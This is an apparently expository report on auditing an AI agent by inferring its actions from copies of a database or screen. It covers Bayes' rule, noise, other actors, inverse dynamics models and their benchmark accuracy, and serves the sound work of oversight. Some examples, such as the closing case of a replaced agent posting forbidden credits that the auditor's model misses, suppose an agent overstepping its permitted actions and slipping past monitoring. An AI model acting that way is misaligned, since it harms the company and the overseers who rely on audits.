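By this measure, recording the ledger field helps twice as much as recording the time of last read. A company more worried about leaked data than about misclassified refunds might choose the time of last read anyway, since the average weights all mistakes equally. The result for emails also depends on knowing that the agent took exactly one action. Otherwise, an unchanged row and read time could mean that the agent sent an email or that it did nothing.

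New fields can be overwritten too. A last-read time keeps only the latest read, so if the agent reads a file at 10:02 and again at 10:09, the 10:10 copy shows only the 10:09 read. An append-only ledger avoids this. For account 4417, it would show whether the rise of 40.00 was one credit or two. But it would show whether the credit came before the freeze ended only if status changes were recorded in the same ledger or had their own timestamps. The ledger would then be close to an action log for everything except silent actions.

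Privacy may be a reason not to store more fields, but the company could store a cryptographic hash of each address instead of the address itself. A hash is a short code computed from the address that is impractical to reverse directly. The auditor couldn't read the new address from the copy, but could run a candidate call, hash the resulting address and compare the two codes. Different addresses almost never share a hash, so hashes narrow the candidates as much as the full text would. The auditor can identify the address this way only if it is among those they try.

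## What do random outcomes and other actors do to the inference?

So far, we have assumed that each action has one fixed result in a given state and that only the agent changes the record. Both assumptions can fail in a working company, where a refund closes the customer's case only some of the time, and clerks and scheduled jobs write to the same table as the agent.

### Where chance enters the record

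There are three points at which it can enter:

- **The agent's choice.** A language-model agent may act differently in two identical situations.
- **The environment's response.** The same action in the same state can have different results, as refunds do.
- **The recording.** A copy can differ from the state it is meant to capture. If the backup job takes a minute to read the table, a credit posted at 10:10:30 reaches the 10:10 copy only if the job hasn't yet passed that row.

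Randomness in the agent's choice enters Bayes' rule only through the prior, π(a | s), so it does no harm when the transition identifies the action. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to lift a freeze or send an email. The status column shows which action it took, so the auditor is right every time, even though nobody could have predicted the choice. The randomness matters only when the transition leaves several candidate actions, as it does when the agent chooses between two silent actions.

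Randomness in the response or the recording changes the forward probabilities instead, and it can make the outcomes of different actions overlap. If r(o | s′) is the probability that a state s′ produces the copy o, the auditor has to replace p(s′ | s, a) in Bayes' rule with

p(o | s, a) = Σ over s′ of r(o | s′) × p(s′ | s, a)

An action with random outcomes can still be identified from the log if no other action could produce the same outcomes. For example, if a billing system gave every refund a random number starting with R and every credit a random number starting with C, the numbers would be unpredictable, but the first letter would still identify the action.

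For two possible actions, the overlap gives the smallest achievable error. Each action has a product of prior and forward probability for each result, and the error is the sum of the smaller product for every result. In the refund example, the smaller product is 0.04 for a closed case and 0.12 for an open one, which add up to the 16% found earlier.

### How noise limits the inference

Measured quantities, such as the load on a server, usually contain some noise. Suppose an agent either starts a report, which raises the load by 1 unit, or does nothing, and the two are equally likely. The recorded change is 0 or 1 plus Gaussian noise, which follows the usual bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The best rule is to infer that the agent started the report if the recorded change is above 0.5. The rule fails when the noise exceeds 0.5 in the wrong direction, so the smallest achievable error is

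Φ(−1 / (2σ))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Smallest achievable error |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 40% |

These figures are averages over all readings, and a single reading can be much more or less informative. For a recorded change y, the odds that the agent started the report are e^((y − 0.5)/σ²). With σ = 0.5, the probability is 50% for a change of 0.5, 88% for a change of 1, and 99.8% for a change of 2. The auditor should report the probability for the specific reading, rather than the average, when making a finding about one interval.

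The prior matters more when the noise is large. If the agent starts a report in only one interval out of ten and σ = 0.5, a recorded change of exactly 1 means there is a 45% probability that the agent started a report in that interval, so the auditor should conclude that it probably didn't.

#### When more readings help

If the noise comes from the meter and is independent across readings, the auditor can average several readings. The average of n readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With σ = 1, averaging four readings of the change reduces the error rate from 31% to 16%, and averaging 16 reduces it to 2%.

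Averaging repeated readings can't remove randomness in the response. Suppose the meter is noisy with σ = 0.5, and the server's load also varies randomly with the same standard deviation but stays fixed once the interval is over. The error rate is 24% with one reading and 19% with the average of four. More readings can't bring it below 16%, because they only measure the final load more precisely. Errors that readings share don't average out either. If somebody recalibrated the meter after the first reading, every later reading would be off by the same amount.

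The same distinction applies to the table of accounts. If a copy missed a credit because of the backup job's timing, the next copy will show it. But once a case has closed, a hundred later copies showing it closed are no more informative than one. When the response to an action is random, a later record helps only if the action affected that record in some other way, as when a refund added a line to the customer's next statement.

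### Who made the change?

Even a perfect record of an unambiguous change may not show which actor made it. Suppose that in any ten-minute interval, the agent adds 20.00 to an account at most once, with probability 0.01, and a scheduled job independently does the same with probability 0.02.

| Who added 20.00 | Probability | Rise in balance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9702 | 0.00 |
| Only the agent | 0.0098 | 20.00 |
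| Only the job | 0.0198 | 20.00 |
| Both | 0.0002 | 40.00 |

The probability that the agent caused a rise of 20.00 is 0.0098 / (0.0098 + 0.0198), or about 33%. An auditor who didn't know about the job would put it at 100%, as would an IDM trained on a test system where the job never ran. Nothing in the IDM's output would reveal the mistake.

The probability that the agent caused a rise depends on how often the agent and the job each add credit. If the agent added 20.00 in 10% of intervals rather than 1%, the probability would be 84%. The company can estimate the job's rate from periods when the agent was switched off. For example, 100 rises in 5,000 such intervals would suggest a rate of 2%. But the job may behave differently when the agent is running. If it credits customers whose cases the agent has just closed, its credits will coincide with the agent's work, and the calculation can no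 longer treat the two as independent.

An auditor can be almost certain that the agent made at least one of several changes without being able to say which. Suppose twelve unrelated accounts each show a rise of 20.00. For each change taken alone, the agent probably didn't make it, but the probability that it made at least one of the twelve is over 99%.

More specific evidence would be better than rates. If the job runs only at midnight, it can't have caused a rise at 10:15. Database permissions may rule out some actors, and a column that records who last changed each row would usually identify the actor responsible. But if the agent and the job used the same database login, the column would show the same name for both.

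An outside change can also hide one of the agent's actions. If a clerk charges a fee of 20.00 and the agent posts a credit of 20.00 in the same interval, the balance doesn't change. So when others can lower balances, an unchanged balance doesn't rule out a credit.

### Separating what the agent controls

When the record is a screenshot or a disk image, an auditor may not have a list of the parts that the agent can change. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied how to find those parts automatically. In *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) describe somebody walking past a pond, who controls their own position but not the ducks moving in view.

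Their model, called an *exogenous block Markov decision process*, splits each state into a part c that the agent controls and an outside part e that it doesn't. The two change separately:

p(s′ | s, a) = p(c′ | c, a) × p(e′ | e)

The model also requires that each observation could have come from only one pair of c and e, so that a perfect observer could separate them.

If we put this product into Bayes' rule, the factor p(e′ | e) is the same for every action, so it cancels. As long as the agent's choice depends only on c, what remains is

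p(a | s, s′) = p(c′ | c, a) π(a | c) / Σ over a′ of p(c′ | c, a′) π(a′ | c)

The ducks' movements have no effect on the inferred action, however complicated they are. In the account table, an interest column that only the billing system can change would cancel out in the same way.

The scheduled job's credits don't cancel, because the job and the agent change the same number. If c is the agent's total credits and e is the job's, the balance shows only their sum, so many pairs would produce the same balance, which the model doesn't allow. The results below therefore apply when the agent and others change different parts of the record, and they don't solve the 33% problem.

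The other condition, that the agent's choices don't depend on e, can also fail. Suppose engineers set a column to "outage" when the service goes down, and the agent posts more credits during outages. The agent doesn't control this column, but the column is still evidence about what the agent did. An auditor should keep it in the prior.

#### Why a one-step model can discard too much

An IDM trained on logged actions doesn't need to retain outside changes, because they don't help predict the action. But Efroni and colleagues point out that the model can also discard differences within the part of the state that the agent controls.

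For example, an agent might move around a circle of nine rooms, numbered 0 to 8 clockwise, going one room in either direction at each step. To identify a move, a model needs only the remainder of each room number after division by three. A clockwise move raises the remainder by one and an anticlockwise move lowers it by one, wrapping between 2 and 0. A model that compresses its input as much as possible would therefore give rooms 0, 3 and 6 the same code. Its codes would be enough to identify every move, but not which of those three rooms the agent was in.

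This may not matter to an auditor who has a copy after every action, but it does when copies are further apart. Three clockwise moves from room 6 lead to room 0, and three anticlockwise moves lead to room 3. A model has to distinguish those two rooms to infer the first move from copies taken three steps apart.

#### Multi-step inverse models

*Multi-step inverse models* learn from observations several steps apart. PPE, an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, tries many fixed sequences of actions and trains a classifier to predict which sequence led to an observation. If the classifier can't distinguish two sequences, PPE treats them as leading to the same controllable state and drops one. The number of trials it needs grows with the number of controllable states and doesn't depend on the number of outside states.

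The proof requires the controllable part to be almost deterministic. For S controllable states and tasks of H steps, the transition probabilities may differ from those of a deterministic system by at most 1/(4SH) in total. With 100 states and 20 steps, the limit is 0.000125. A refund that closes a case 80% of the time differs from a deterministic one by 0.4, which is far above that limit.

Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a simulated combination lock with ten possible actions at each step and distracting bits that changed at random. PPE solved locks of up to 40 steps. Only one of the five other methods solved any locks, and those had at most ten steps. In a grid world with ellipses drifting over the image, PPE needed about 200,000 trials per time step before it stopped merging action sequences that led to different states.

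Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, propose a simpler method called AC-State. It trains an encoder f, which gives each observation x a code, together with a model that predicts only the first action between two observations k steps apart. The loss is

−log p(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ), k)

where k varies at random from 1 up to a maximum K. Many encoders achieve the lowest loss, including one that keeps the entire observation, so AC-State chooses one that uses as few codes as possible. That removes the outside part.

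Lamb and colleagues collected about six hours of data from a robot arm that moved between nine positions, surrounded by a television, flashing lights and people walking past. AC-State recovered the nine positions and discarded the rest. A one-step inverse model merged the centre-left, centre and centre-right positions, as the theory predicted. In another experiment, the image showed nine mazes, each with its own agent, but the training data included only one agent's actions. With 3,000 examples, AC-State identified that agent's position almost perfectly and discarded information about the other eight.

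The proof for AC-State makes several assumptions:

- There are finitely many controllable states and actions.
- The controllable part is deterministic.
- The agent can get from any controllable state to any other within D steps.
- The agent's choices in the training data don't depend on the outside part, and they cover every controllable state and action.

The account agent breaks at least two of these assumptions. A refund doesn't always close a case, and the agent can't return an account to an earlier state because none of its tools can lower a balance. Lamb and colleagues note that the limit on D rules out irreversible changes. Only part of their proof requires determinism, so the method may still work without it, but the guarantee doesn't apply.

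#### Where multi-step models fail

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found two errors in the claim that AC-State always recovers the controllable part. One is Lamb and colleagues' argument that a maximum gap of K = D between observations is enough. Levine and colleagues give a counterexample with four states and D = 3, in which the model can distinguish two of the states only at a gap of four steps. They prove that a maximum gap of 2D² + D, or 21 steps for D = 3, is enough if any gap is.

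The other error concerns systems that move in a fixed cycle, such as one that can return to a given state only after an even number of steps. From the same starting state, such a system can't reach two states at different points in the cycle in the same number of steps, so the model may never have to distinguish them, whatever the gap.

Levine and colleagues' solution, ACDF, also trains a forward model to predict the next code from the current code and the action. If the encoder merges two states that lead to different results, that prediction fails, which forces the encoder to separate them. On a version of the nine mazes with cyclic movement, ACDF learned a usable encoder in 19 of 20 training runs and AC-State in one. Both succeeded in all 20 runs on the original mazes.

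They describe these failures as edge cases, since one state that can lead directly to itself should be enough to avoid both. The account agent has many such states, because reading an account does not change the table. Its random outcomes and irreversible actions are a more serious obstacle.

Recent work uses inverse models well beyond what the proofs cover. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) trains a one-step model with continuous states and actions, possibly random dynamics and no limit on the number of codes. By the paper's own account, this setting differs from that of the AC-State theory in every important respect. The closest theoretical support it cites covers a linear model of imitation across several tasks. An auditor using such a model would need to rely on tests rather than a guarantee.

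### Learning from records without action labels

All of these methods need examples with logged actions. Without any, separating the agent from other actors can be impossible. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) explains why with a grid of identical mazes, each containing an agent. We want to follow only one agent, but a video of the grid doesn't show which one. A model therefore has to encode the positions of all the agents, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of mazes. AC-State handled nine mazes with 3,000 examples because it had one agent's actions.

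Misra and colleagues prove that in some environments, no compact representation learned from video alone is good enough for later learning, even with unlimited video. The proof covers the worst case, and they expect learning from video to work when the agent's actions explain most of the change on screen, as in many 3D games.

Their experiments suggest that persistent outside activity does more damage than random flicker. They drew coloured diamonds over images of a simple navigation game. When the diamonds jumped around at random in every frame, a model trained to predict later frames was still nearly as useful for learning the game. When the diamonds followed steady paths, the model became much less useful. A second method, which learns to recognise which frames belong together, failed completely because it could succeed at its training task by tracking the diamonds and ignoring the player.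 A method trained with action labels still worked well.

An auditor could face the same difficulty with a customer table. If an agent and eight clerks each handle a ninth of the accounts in much the same way, the auditor can't tell from copies of the table alone which accounts are the agent's, but could with a few logged calls.

#### Latent actions with distractors

Latent action models, which learn their own codes for changes, are particularly vulnerable to outside noise because each code can hold only limited information. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) cites an earlier finding that these models may encode the noise rather than the agent's actions if the noise varies more. If a billing job changed balances by hundreds and the agent changed them by 5.00, a small code would probably describe the billing job.

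In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues measured the effect of distractors on four simulated robots. They added moving background videos, camera shake and colour changes, and collected 5,000 runs for each robot. LAPO, the model with the limited code, learned poor codes in these conditions. Policies trained on its codes did worse than policies that imitated the few runs with logged actions.

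Nikulin and colleagues then changed LAPO in several ways, including training it on observations up to ten steps apart and making its code 64 times larger. They measured the quality of the codes by how accurately a simple linear model could predict the true action from them, and the changes improved this measure eightfold. But the larger code also contained much of the background, and the resulting policies still did only slightly better than simple imitation.

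Using a few action labels while the model was still learning its codes had a larger effect. With labels for about 2.5% of the runs, policies performed more than four times as well as those trained without labels at this stage, and reached 44% of the score of imitation with every action labelled. All the methods compared had the same labels, so the gain came from using them earlier.

An ordinary IDM trained on the same labels was less accurate when the background videos were new to it. The combined model had seen a wider range of backgrounds in the unlabelled runs. This suggests that an auditor should train the model on copies from the live system, with its clerks and scheduled jobs, as well as on logged calls from a quiet test system. But databases differ from simulated robots, and none of these studies tested whether the benefit carries over.

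#### Alternatives to action labels

*Segment to Focus* (2026) aims to improve latent actions in the presence of visual distractors without using true actions to learn them. The method still needs a small labelled set afterwards to translate the latent actions into real ones.

*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) relies on knowing who was acting. If several demonstrators have different habits but each action has the same effects no matter who takes it, comparing the demonstrators can reveal those effects.

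A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose the company replaced its agent with a new version halfway through the year, and knows that the old version chose refunds over credits 60% of the time and the new one 20%. After a rise in balance, cases closed 52% of the time under the old version and 24% under the new one. If x is the probability that a refund closes a case and y is the probability that a credit does, then

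0.6x + 0.4y = 0.52

0.2x + 0.8y = 0.24

The solution is x = 0.8 and y = 0.1, so the company has recovered both forward probabilities without any logged calls. The paper addresses the harder problem in which the habits are also unknown.

The method depends on the exclusion assumption that the demonstrator's identity affects the next state only through the action. If the company changed its billing rules on the day it switched versions, the comparison would mix the effects of the two changes.

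### Why rerunning the agent doesn't prove what it did

An auditor who still has access to the agent can give it the same task again, but a language-model agent makes random choices and may act differently the second time. If it posts a credit in the rerun, that shows only that it could have posted one in the original run. Gruber and Hilgert ran into this difficulty with OpenClaw.

An auditor can estimate the agent's policy by rerunning the agent many times. If it chooses a refund in 60 of 100 reruns, the auditor's prior for a refund is about 60%. The auditor still has to combine that prior with the evidence from the copies using Bayes' rule.

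Reruns are also weak evidence that the agent didn't do something. If an action never occurs in 20 reruns, its true probability could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 reruns in which the action never occurs.

A better approach is to rerun the agent on a working copy of the environment and keep only the reruns that end in the recorded state. Suppose the agent makes 60 refunds and 40 credits in 100 reruns, and the case closes after 48 of the refunds and 4 of the credits. If the log shows a closed case, the auditor keeps those 52 reruns, and 92% of them are refunds. This matches the answer from Bayes' rule, but the auditor didn't need to know the policy or the forward probabilities.

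Finding a rerun that matches the whole log becomes impractical for long records. If each step of a rerun has an even chance of matching the log, only about one rerun in a million will match all 20 steps of a 20-step record. The auditor could instead restart from each recorded state and rerun one step at a time, but would lose whatever the agent remembered from earlier steps.

Even many reruns help only if the agent starts from the same input, which a state-only log usually doesn't include. The auditor would need the customer's message, the company's instructions and the version of the model in use that day. Some agents also keep memory between sessions. OpenClaw, for instance, stores facts in text files and later loads them as context, so a rerun with today's files gives the model different text from the original run. If the auditor guesses any of this, the reruns estimate the policy for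 the guessed input, which may differ from the policy that produced the log.

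## How accurate are inferred actions when the truth is known?

If some of an agent's sessions have both an action log and copies of the state, a tester can hide the log, infer the actions from the copies and count how many match. Researchers have run tests like this on video games, computer screens and people's hands, and less direct ones on robots. All of these tests use images as states rather than database rows. Scores range from 8% to 97%, and much of the difference comes from the tests' different definitions of a correct answer.

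### Key presses in Minecraft

The 2022 Minecraft model by Baker and colleagues, trained on 1,962 hours of recorded play, inferred key presses with 90.6% accuracy on contractors' recordings excluded from its training data. Mouse movements are numeric, so the researchers measured those predictions using R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. The model's R² was 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

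The model labels 20 frames a second, which makes its accuracy hard to translate into events. A player has to attack a tree for 60 frames in a row to get one log of wood. A mistake about whether the player was attacking could count as 60 errors, while an error in one of those frames wouldn't matter if we only want to know whether the player cut the wood. Tool calls are easier to score because each call is a separate event.

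The 90.6% also doesn't show which keys the model gets wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-Training* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2025) tests the same IDM on real game video and gives common and rare keys equal weight in the score. It sorts the keys into seven groups, such as "forward, backward or neither" and "attack or not", and averages the results. Precision was 0.88 and recall 0.86, for an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 0.87. The clips were only 16 frames long, and the paper notes that the IDM is more accurate on longer ones.

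Ye and colleagues wanted to use the IDM to evaluate a model that generates game video. If the IDM can recover the intended actions from a generated clip, the clip presumably shows them properly. When preparing their training data, they removed frames with menus open and frames in which nothing moved, because the IDM couldn't process them. A still scene, like two identical copies of the account table, shows no change from which to infer an action.

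#### One retouched detail

In one example, Ye and colleagues retouched only the cracks in a tree trunk that a player was hitting, and the IDM's prediction changed from "attack" to "attack, back", adding a key the player hadn't pressed.

The paper presents this sensitivity as an advantage, since it lets the IDM catch small faults in generated video. It also shows the IDM distinguishing walking from sprinting in frames that look almost the same. For an auditor, the sensitivity is more of a risk, because heavily compressing a screenshot or blacking out a customer's name changes small details and might change the inferred action. One example doesn't show how often that would happen, but an auditor could measure it by compressing or redacting screenshots whose actions are known and counting how many inferred actions change.

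### Clicks and typing on web pages

Song and colleagues tested their screen model on 600 web transitions, 100 for each of six action types. The transitions came from the same automated program that produced the training data, but the model hadn't trained on them. The researchers ran the same transitions through Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and TongUI, an earlier labelling system that uses a computer-operating agent to name the actions.

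| Action | Trained IDM | TongUI | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 95% | 72% | 68% |
| Release | 90% | 67% | 71% |
| Scroll | 93% | 75% | 55% |
| Type | 86% | 71% | 77% |
| Wait | 97% | 88% | 92% |
| Move | 89% | 61% | 65% |
| All, type and arguments correct | 91.7% | 72.3% | 70.5% |
| All, type correct | 95.8% | 84.3% | 81.5% |

The six individual rows seem to measure accuracy on both action type and arguments, because their average matches the combined type-and-argument figure for the IDM and TongUI. Gemini's rows average 71.3%, slightly more than its printed total. The IDM doesn't predict how far a scroll went, so its 93% for scrolls presumably reflects the type alone.

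The row figures are approximate because there are only 100 transitions per type. A score of 86% for typing is compatible with a true rate from about 78% to 91%, and the difference between 93% for scrolls and 90% for releases could easily be chance. The gap between 95% and 68% for clicks is too large to be chance.

The last two rows show how often a model predicted the right type of action but the wrong arguments. When the type was right, the arguments were wrong in about one in 23 predictions for the IDM and about one in seven for each of the other two systems. Such predictions may be useless to an auditor. If an agent clicked "Approve" and the model predicts a click on the "Reject" button beside it, the action type is correct, but a finding based on that prediction would be the opposite of the truth.

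### Finding actions in a continuous recording

Every pair of screenshots in that test had exactly one action between them. A continuous screen recording isn't divided this way, so a model also has to find when each action happened. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between two models. A detector finds each action and gives its type, start and end. A second model then infers the arguments, such as the position of a click or the text typed. The detector was trained on 154 hours of screen recordings with logged mouse and keyboard events, and the second model on 512,000 short clips with the same kind of log.

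#### Detection

The researchers tested the detector on 23 hours of other recordings, which contained 20,282 logged events. They counted a detection as correct if it had the right type and overlapped the real event in time.

| Action | Real events | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 14,247 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Scroll | 1,691 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Type | 2,040 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Drag | 1,462 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
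| Press a key | 842 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| All | 20,282 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

The detector missed about 6,000 events. It did worst on key presses, finding about 70 of 842 and reporting more than 100 that never happened. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how little a key press changes the screen. The training recordings contained 138,660 key events, more than any other type except clicks, so a shortage of examples probably isn't the reason. If an agent could have deleted a file with a keyboard shortcut, an auditor shouldn't take the lack of a detected key press as evidence that it didn't.

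#### Timing

The scoring rule accepts any overlap in time, so a detected click that lasted from second 2 to second 9 would match a real click at second 8.9. Lu and colleagues describe their timing as precise to the millisecond, but this test doesn't measure that, and they reduced the training video to four frames a second, or one every 250 milliseconds. An auditor checking whether an agent clicked "Send" before or after a supervisor's approval would want to know the typical error in the detected times, which precision and recall don't measure.

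#### Arguments

To check the arguments, Lu and colleagues ran the second model on online tutorials that neither model had seen. Nobody had logged the actions in these videos, so human reviewers assessed 500 predictions blind, judging from the frames before and after each action whether the predicted action would plausibly have caused the change. They accepted 65.8% overall. The rate was 73.5% for scrolls, 71.3% for clicks and 67.1% for typed text, but only about 36% for key presses and 37% for drags. The figure for drags comes from just 22 predictions. Since several actions can fit the same change, the 65.8% may overstate how often the model was right.

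On ten unseen tutorials, the detector found about 70% of the actions. If 65.8% of those also had acceptable arguments, the two models together would recover about 46% of the actions. This estimate is rough because actions that are hard to detect may also have arguments that are hard to infer.

### General models shown two screenshots

An auditor without labelled sessions might ask a general vision-language model, which takes both images and text, what happened between two screenshots. In Song and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash got the action and its arguments right about 70% of the time. More recently, *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested eight models on 1,550 pairs of screenshots from an Ubuntu desktop. The screenshots in each pair were taken about a second apart, before and after one recorded action. Without a description of the user's task, the models had to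 identify the action as a click, drag, scroll, text entry or key command, and then give its arguments.

The best F1 score was 0.96 for clicks but 0.76 for drags. When a model recognised a drag, it usually located it well. In this test, the type of action was harder to infer than its position, whereas in the web test wrong arguments counted only as an additional kind of error.

These scores apply only to pairs that human reviewers had judged answerable. The reviewers removed a pair if the second screenshot didn't clearly show the action's effect, or if several actions would have explained the change equally well. Across this task and a second one, they kept 2,013 of 3,209 candidates, or 63%. An auditor can't discard the difficult transitions in a log. If a model were right on 95% of pairs like those kept and 50% of pairs like those removed, its overall accuracy would be 78%.

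The second task was to put three shuffled screenshots in order, which an auditor might need to do if the timestamps were lost. The best accuracy was 65.1%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The models tended to repeat the order used in the prompt, so an auditor should ask several times, changing the order each time.

Further training might make general models better at inferring actions. In *Can VLMs Predict Future States?*, Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2025) found that training such a model to describe the action between two images was significantly easier than training it to generate the image that follows an action. That comparison doesn't show how accurate the descriptions would be in an audit.

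### What an average can hide

*InvPatch*, by Rašajski, Makantasis and colleagues, reports the highest score of any test here, 97.21%. The researchers used 2,500 clips, about two hours and 20 minutes in total, from MUGEN, a synthetic collection of clips from a simple platform game. They repeatedly trained the model on four-fifths of the clips and tested it on the rest. The model had to choose one of seven actions for every frame. Always choosing the most common action would have been right 31.57% of the time.

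The true actions were derived from data about the character's position and movement, rather than from a log of key presses. If a player pressed "left" while standing against a wall, the true action would presumably be labeled "inaction". This makes the test easier than most audits, because it leaves out actions that change nothing.

The model was right on only 61% of upward jumps. These made up about 2,000 of roughly 240,000 frames, so the mistakes barely affected the average. If the model had got every upward jump wrong, its overall accuracy would still have been about 96.7%. For an auditor, the rare action may be the only one that matters, as when an agent reads thousands of accounts and deletes one.

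A model can infer some rare actions more accurately than common ones. Rašajski and colleagues also tested their method on 540 real recordings of six people doing kitchen and workshop tasks with both hands. It inferred each hand's action with 88.99% accuracy, compared with 23.63% for always choosing the most common action. Accuracy was between 67% and 76% for approaching an object, moving away from it and lifting it, although each of these had more than 10,000 examples. It was 92% for drinking with the left hand, which had fewer than 1,000. The researchers suggest that the model has trouble with depth and vertical direction. An auditor therefore needs to see a model's accuracy for each action, because counting examples isn't enough to work out which ones it will confuse.

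#### How often a reported action is real

Even a model's accuracy on one type of action isn't enough for an auditor to judge how far to trust its reports of that action. Suppose a model recognises 90% of refunds and mislabels 1% of other actions as refunds. If one action in 100 is a refund, out of 10,000 actions the model will correctly label 90 refunds and wrongly label 99 other actions as refunds. Fewer than half of the refunds it reports will be real, although it will have correctly sorted 98.9% of all actions into refunds and non-refunds.

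In a test with six equally common types of action, like the web page test, about 95% of the same model's reported refunds would be real. Such a test is good for comparing models, but an auditor should recalculate precision using how often the agent takes each action.

### When the state lags behind the command

A test can also match a change to the wrong action if the recorded state lags behind the command. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured this lag in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*. Their robots' recorded positions took four steps to reflect a command, or a fifth of a second at 20 steps per second. They allowed for this by deriving the robot's state at each step from the command inferred for four steps earlier.

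If a tester matched commands and states by timestamp alone, a command to close the hand would be paired with a transition in which the hand hadn't moved yet. An inverse dynamics model (IDM) trained on such pairs would learn the wrong association, and one that correctly inferred the command behind a movement might be marked wrong.

Credits that stay pending before they reach the balance would cause the same problem in the account table. A tester could measure the delay by posting a few credits to a test account, then shift the log by that amount before scoring.

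#### Scoring by replay

Lee and colleagues turned videos of people into videos of a robot doing the same tasks, and used an IDM to infer the robot's commands. No real robot had performed these movements, so there were no true commands to compare with. Instead, the researchers replayed the inferred commands in a simulated copy of each scene. The robot completed the task in 69.7% of 66 episodes, compared with 34.8% when the commands were calculated directly from the position of the person's hand.

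This resembles forward testing, except that the result only has to complete the task rather than match every recorded state, so different commands could succeed. Lee and colleagues also note that their inferred actions can't capture forces, so the IDM can't distinguish two grips that look alike on video, even if one is much firmer.

### Labels judged by the agents they train

Many researchers judge inferred labels by how well an agent trained on them performs, but an agent can improve even when some of the labels are wrong. Lu and colleagues trained an agent on 1.52 million steps labelled by their two models. Its success rate on a set of desktop tasks rose from 9.3% to 15.8%, even though the reviewers had rejected about a third of the sampled arguments.

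The effect of training on inferred labels also depends on the agent. Song and colleagues trained two agents on TongUI's labels, which were right about 72% of the time in their test. Qwen 2.5-VL improved from 1.9% to 5.4% on desktop tasks, but UI-TARS-1.5, which was already much better at using computers, fell from 27.3% to 23.8%. With the IDM's labels, both improved, to 13.0% and 31.1% respectively. The better labels produced better agents, but an auditor couldn't have estimated the accuracy of TongUI's labels from either agent's score.

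*Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of world models, calls the quality of inferred action labels an under-discussed problem and warns that errors accumulate in situations near the edge of the training data. An auditor evaluating a published IDM should first check whether its developers compared its inferred actions with recorded ones. If they report only an agent's success rate, the IDM's accuracy is unknown.

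### Errors over a sequence

An auditor may need to reconstruct a whole session rather than one action. If errors are independent and each action is inferred correctly with probability p, all n actions are inferred correctly with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps all correct | 50 steps all correct | 200 steps all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
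| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

With the web-page IDM's 91.7% per-step accuracy, a model would get every step of a 50-step session right about 1.3% of the time. To get 95% of such sessions completely right, it would need about 99.9% accuracy per step, well above any score reported here.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a model is right on 99% of steps in half of all sessions and on 81% in the other half, perhaps because those sessions involve an unfamiliar program. Its average accuracy is still 90%, but about 30% of its 50-step reconstructions are completely correct, instead of the 0.5% expected if errors were independent. If every error fell in the same tenth of sessions, 90% of reconstructions would be completely correct. A tester who has complete logged sessions should therefore count the fully correct reconstructions directly rather than estimate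 their number from per-step accuracy.

When a model infers each action from the recorded states before and after that action, an error at one step doesn't carry over to the next, because the recorded states are correct whatever the model inferred earlier. But Rašajski and colleagues' method infers each action partly from the actions it has already inferred, so a mistake can carry over.

How much these errors matter depends on what an auditor wants to show. Only one inferred action has to be correct to show that an agent changed a particular address, but to show that it never clicked "Delete" in 50 steps, the auditor has to rule out a missed click at every step.

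At 90% accuracy, about five of the 50 inferred actions will be wrong, but the auditor can't tell which five from the accuracy figure. The model's probabilities might help identify them. Suppose it gives 40 of its answers a probability of 99% and the other ten a probability of 54%. If the model is well calibrated, almost all the errors will be among those ten, and the auditor can look for other evidence about them. Accuracy, precision and recall measure only a model's final answers, so two models with the same score can differ greatly in how well their probabilities identify the mistakes.

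## Does that accuracy carry over to a deployed agent?

An IDM's test score measures its accuracy on the agent or people who produced the test sessions. An auditor wants to know how accurate it will be on a different agent, which may have a newer model, other instructions and other customers. The score should largely carry over for familiar state changes that only one action can produce. For other changes, the IDM's answer depends partly on the habits of whoever it learned from, which the audited agent may not share.

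### When the agent's habits change

The dependence comes from the policy term in Bayes' rule. *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines an IDM by the same formula and gives each policy its own IDM. Two agents that use the same tools on the same table can therefore have different IDMs that are both correct.

Suppose the company tells its agent to settle disputed charges with refunds and forbids credits, because a credit leaves the disputed charge in the company's revenue. The copies of the table have a balance column but no column for open cases, so a refund of 20.00 and a credit of 20.00 leave the same record. The company trains an IDM on 10,000 logged balance increases of this kind, ten of which were forbidden credits. The IDM learns to give a credit a probability of 0.1%, which is correct for that agent.

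The company then replaces the model behind the agent, and the new version posts a credit for 30% of disputed charges. Each rise in balance looks the same as before, so the IDM still assigns a 0.1% probability to a credit. Over 1,000 such rises, its probabilities imply one forbidden credit, but the agent posted 300. An auditor who picks the most probable action each time will find none of them.

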